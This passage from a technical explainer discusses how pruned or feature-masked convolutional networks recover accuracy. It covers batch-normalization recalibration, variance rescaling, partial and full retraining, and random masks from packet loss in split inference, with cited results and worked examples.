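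The percentages do not carry over, because removing whole feature maps usually does more damage than removing the same share of scattered weights, as it did in AlexNet. The pruning results also look better because Saikumar and Varghese removed the smallest weights, and random removal did far more damage in their tests. A random feature mask removes important and unimportant features alike. However, Saikumar and Varghese damaged layers throughout the network, while many masking experiments cover only one layer, so the shrinkage has less chance to accumulate. No measurement here shows the net effect of these differences for a randomly masked convolutional layer.

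Deleting a filter's incoming weights gives its channel a mean and a variance of zero, so after recalibration the normalization layer outputs $\beta$ for that channel on every image. The intact channel's average output from this layer, before the ReLU, is also $\beta$. Recalibrating such a channel thus has the same effect as filling in the mean.

### Restoring scale without restoring information

Recalibration worked perfectly in the cat-and-dog example because the mask halved every sum. Suppose the mask had instead turned the four sums into 3, 1, 3 and 1. They again have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so recalibration turns them into 1, −1, 1 and −1. These values have the same mean and variance as the intact ones, but they carry no information about whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

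This limit appears at high sparsity. Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, tested four convolutional networks adapted from ImageNet to smaller data sets. They removed the smallest weights across each network and recalibrated with 20 batches of 128 images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Intact | 70% removed: before | After | 90% removed: before | After |
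|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.8% | 37.7% | 88.5% | 8.2% | 53.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.3% | 10.9% | 88.6% | 10.0% | 28.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.8% | 40.7% | 86.3% | 9.3% | 16.1% |
| VGG-16 | 87.4% | 52.2% | 83.4% | 11.9% | 38.9% |

At 70% sparsity, all four networks came within seven points of their intact accuracy, but at 90% the best was 39 points short. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. With 90% of its weights removed, the recalibrated ResNet-50 scored 86.4% on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, but only 4.0% on CIFAR-100.

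Zhan and colleagues tried to improve on recalibration by first rescaling each channel to its intact variance. If pruning reduces a channel's variance from 4 to 0.0001, the required factor is $\sqrt{4/0.0001}=200$, which mostly amplifies noise. They therefore pull the factor towards 1 when little variance is left:

$$\text{factor}=s\sqrt{\frac{v_{\text{intact}}}{v_{\text{pruned}}}}+(1-s),\qquad s=\frac{v_{\text{pruned}}}{v_{\text{pruned}}+\lambda}$$

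$\lambda$ is the median variance of the pruned channels in the layer. If $\lambda = 1$, the nearly dead channel gets a factor of 1.02, and a channel whose variance fell from 4 to 1 gets 1.5 instead of 2.

On CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, this raised ResNet-50 from 28.0% with recalibration alone to 55.6%. A single factor for each whole layer gave 41.0%. In VGG-16, which has no residual connections, both kinds of rescaling made accuracy worse than recalibration alone. (Zhan and colleagues attribute the single-factor method to Saikumar and Varghese, whose own method changes only the stored statistics.)

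It is surprising that the factors help at all. Multiplying a channel by 3 also multiplies its mean and standard deviation by 3, so a normalization layer directly after it, with accurate new statistics, should cancel the change almost exactly. The most likely explanation is that 20 batches were too few for accurate statistics. If a channel's true variance is 0.01 and its moving average starts at 1, the estimate after 20 batches is about 0.13 with the common default update weight of 0.1, or about 13 times the true value.

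Zhan and colleagues found that the differences between methods narrowed as they used more batches, which fits this explanation. If that explanation is right, the results for 90% sparsity understate what recalibration can do.

Recalibration also showed limits in a brief test outside image classification. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) removed 80% of the weights from a small convolutional network that classifies internet traffic, then fine-tuned it. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight, was 0.271, against 0.542 for the intact network. Recalibration raised it to 0.502. But recalibration recovered nothing when applied before fine-tuning, and on a second data set it recovered only 38% of the loss.

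### Retraining a small part of the network

Even when a signal has the right scale, the weights that receive it can be unsuited to it after the damage. Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023) asked in *PERP* how many parameters need retraining after pruning. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they retrained only the biases and the scales and shifts of batch normalization, which are about 0.21% of the parameters (roughly 55,000 of 26 million). They compared this with recalibration alone and with full retraining, using one or five passes through the training data.

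Both recalibration and the small update recovered much of the lost accuracy. At high sparsity, full retraining was better. Zimmer and colleagues show this as curves and don't give the exact sparsity above which it holds for ResNet-50.

Their results for OPT-2.7B, a language model, give a rough idea of how the gap can grow. The table shows its average accuracy on a set of language tasks. The intact model scored 47.8%.

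| Weights removed | No retraining | Biases only (0.03% of parameters) | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.0% | 46.8% | 47.0% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| 60% | 35.3% | 42.8% | 44.5% |
| 70% | 32.4% | 39.5% | 42.4% |

Up to 50% sparsity, retraining only the biases was nearly as good as retraining the whole network, but at 70% it was three points worse. In convolutional networks, bias retraining may start to fall behind at a different sparsity.

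A small update has limits because a new scale multiplies a feature map's contribution to every later sum by the same factor. Suppose two identical features, A and B, feed two class scores. A has weights of 5 and −3, and B has weights of −4 and 4, so together they add the feature's value to each score. If the mask removes B, A's weights must both become 1 to keep the scores the same. Rescaling A by a nonzero $a$ gives $5a$ and $-3a$, which have opposite signs, and a shift cannot help because it adds the same amount for every image. Full retraining can change the two weights separately.

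### Retraining after the loss of whole filters

Meyes and colleagues tested how well a VGG-19 recovers after losing filters from layer 33 or layer 46, the two layers where their ablations had done the most damage. They froze the layers before the damaged one and retrained the rest on ImageNet. With a quarter of the layer's filters removed, the networks came within one percentage point of their original top-5 accuracy after one epoch, and further epochs added little. In layer 46, the initial drop in accuracy varied by up to 30 points between copies of the network, but the size of the drop hardly affected the recovery.

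They then damaged the layer repeatedly. In each round they chose a quarter of its original filters at random, removed any that were still there, and retrained for at least five epochs. On average, $0.75^k$ of the filters remain after $k$ rounds, so five or six rounds leave about 20%. At that point, top-5 accuracy was still within four points of the original.

Some of the recovery in the first epoch may have been recalibration. *EagleEye*, by Li and colleagues, notes that ordinary fine-tuning also updates the normalization statistics, and Meyes and colleagues did not test updating those statistics alone. They also don't mention holding the removed filters at zero during retraining. If those filters could become nonzero again, recovery would have been easier than with a permanent mask.

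The damage was also limited to one layer. In *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) removed filters throughout VGG-16 and ResNet-50, working from the last layer to the first and retraining after each layer and again at the end. Networks that lost 25% to 50% of their filters at random performed as well as those pruned by the best available ranking methods. So retraining can largely remove the difference between random and carefully chosen masks, which is very large in a classifier that hasn't been retrained.

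Mittal and colleagues expected recovery to be almost impossible with 90% of the filters gone. The VGG-19 result is compatible with this expectation, because that experiment damaged only one layer and left the rest of the network intact.

Retraining can restore information as well as scale, depending on which layers it changes. If the damaged layer is retrained, its remaining filters can learn to detect what the lost ones detected, since the image is still available. In split inference, a server that retrains only its own half can learn to make better use of the features it receives, as a new linear probe does, but it can't recover information about the image that those features don't contain.

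### When the mask changes with every image

Recalibration and retraining suit fixed masks because a fixed mask always produces the same damaged network. Recalibration can measure that network's feature means and variances, and retraining can adjust its weights to suit the damage. These methods are less suited to packet loss, which produces a different damaged network for every image.

An engineer can still recalibrate with fresh random masks at the expected loss rate. Suppose a channel's mean before masking is $\mu=\sum_i w_i\mu_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the average of feature $i$. Without rescaling, its mean over random masks is $q\mu$, and recalibration stores that value. The mean under any one mask varies around $q\mu$ with variance $q(1-q)\sum_i w_i^2\mu_i^2$, as in the margin calculation, and recalibration doesn't remove this variance.

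Two channels can each have 100 inputs, an intact mean of 4 and an intact standard deviation of 2, yet respond differently to recalibration when half their inputs are masked. In the first channel, every input adds 0.04 to the mean. Its mean under a random mask is typically within 0.2 of the stored value, so recalibration works well. In the second channel, 55 inputs add 0.4 each and 45 subtract 0.4 each. Its mean typically misses the stored value by about 2, or one intact standard deviation, and the direction of the error depends on the mask.

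A changing loss rate adds another error. If an engineer recalibrates at 30% loss, the stored mean is $0.7\mu$, but the true mean is $0.9\mu$ at 10% loss and $0.5\mu$ at 50%. For a channel with $\mu = 2\sigma$, both errors are 0.4 times the channel's standard deviation without loss. A server that knows how many packets are missing could choose between several stored sets of statistics. *LCS* (2021), which studies networks that users can compress by different amounts after training, notes that storing separate statistics for each compression level prevents the use of arbitrary levels in between.

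*LCS* instead normalizes each image over groups of channels, using the mean and variance of that image's own activations. The layer therefore has no stored statistics to go out of date, and it adapts to whatever share of the features reaches it. But the network must be trained with this normalization, so the method can't repair an existing batch-normalized classifier. It also can't undo opposite shifts in two channels of the same group, because both channels share one mean.

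Retraining for one mask doesn't help with the next. Packet loss produces a different mask each time, so fine-tuning for it has to apply a new random mask at every step, as in the dropout tuning that Itahara and colleagues used. The resulting weights are a compromise across many masks, whereas a network with a permanent fault can adapt fully to the features it still has.
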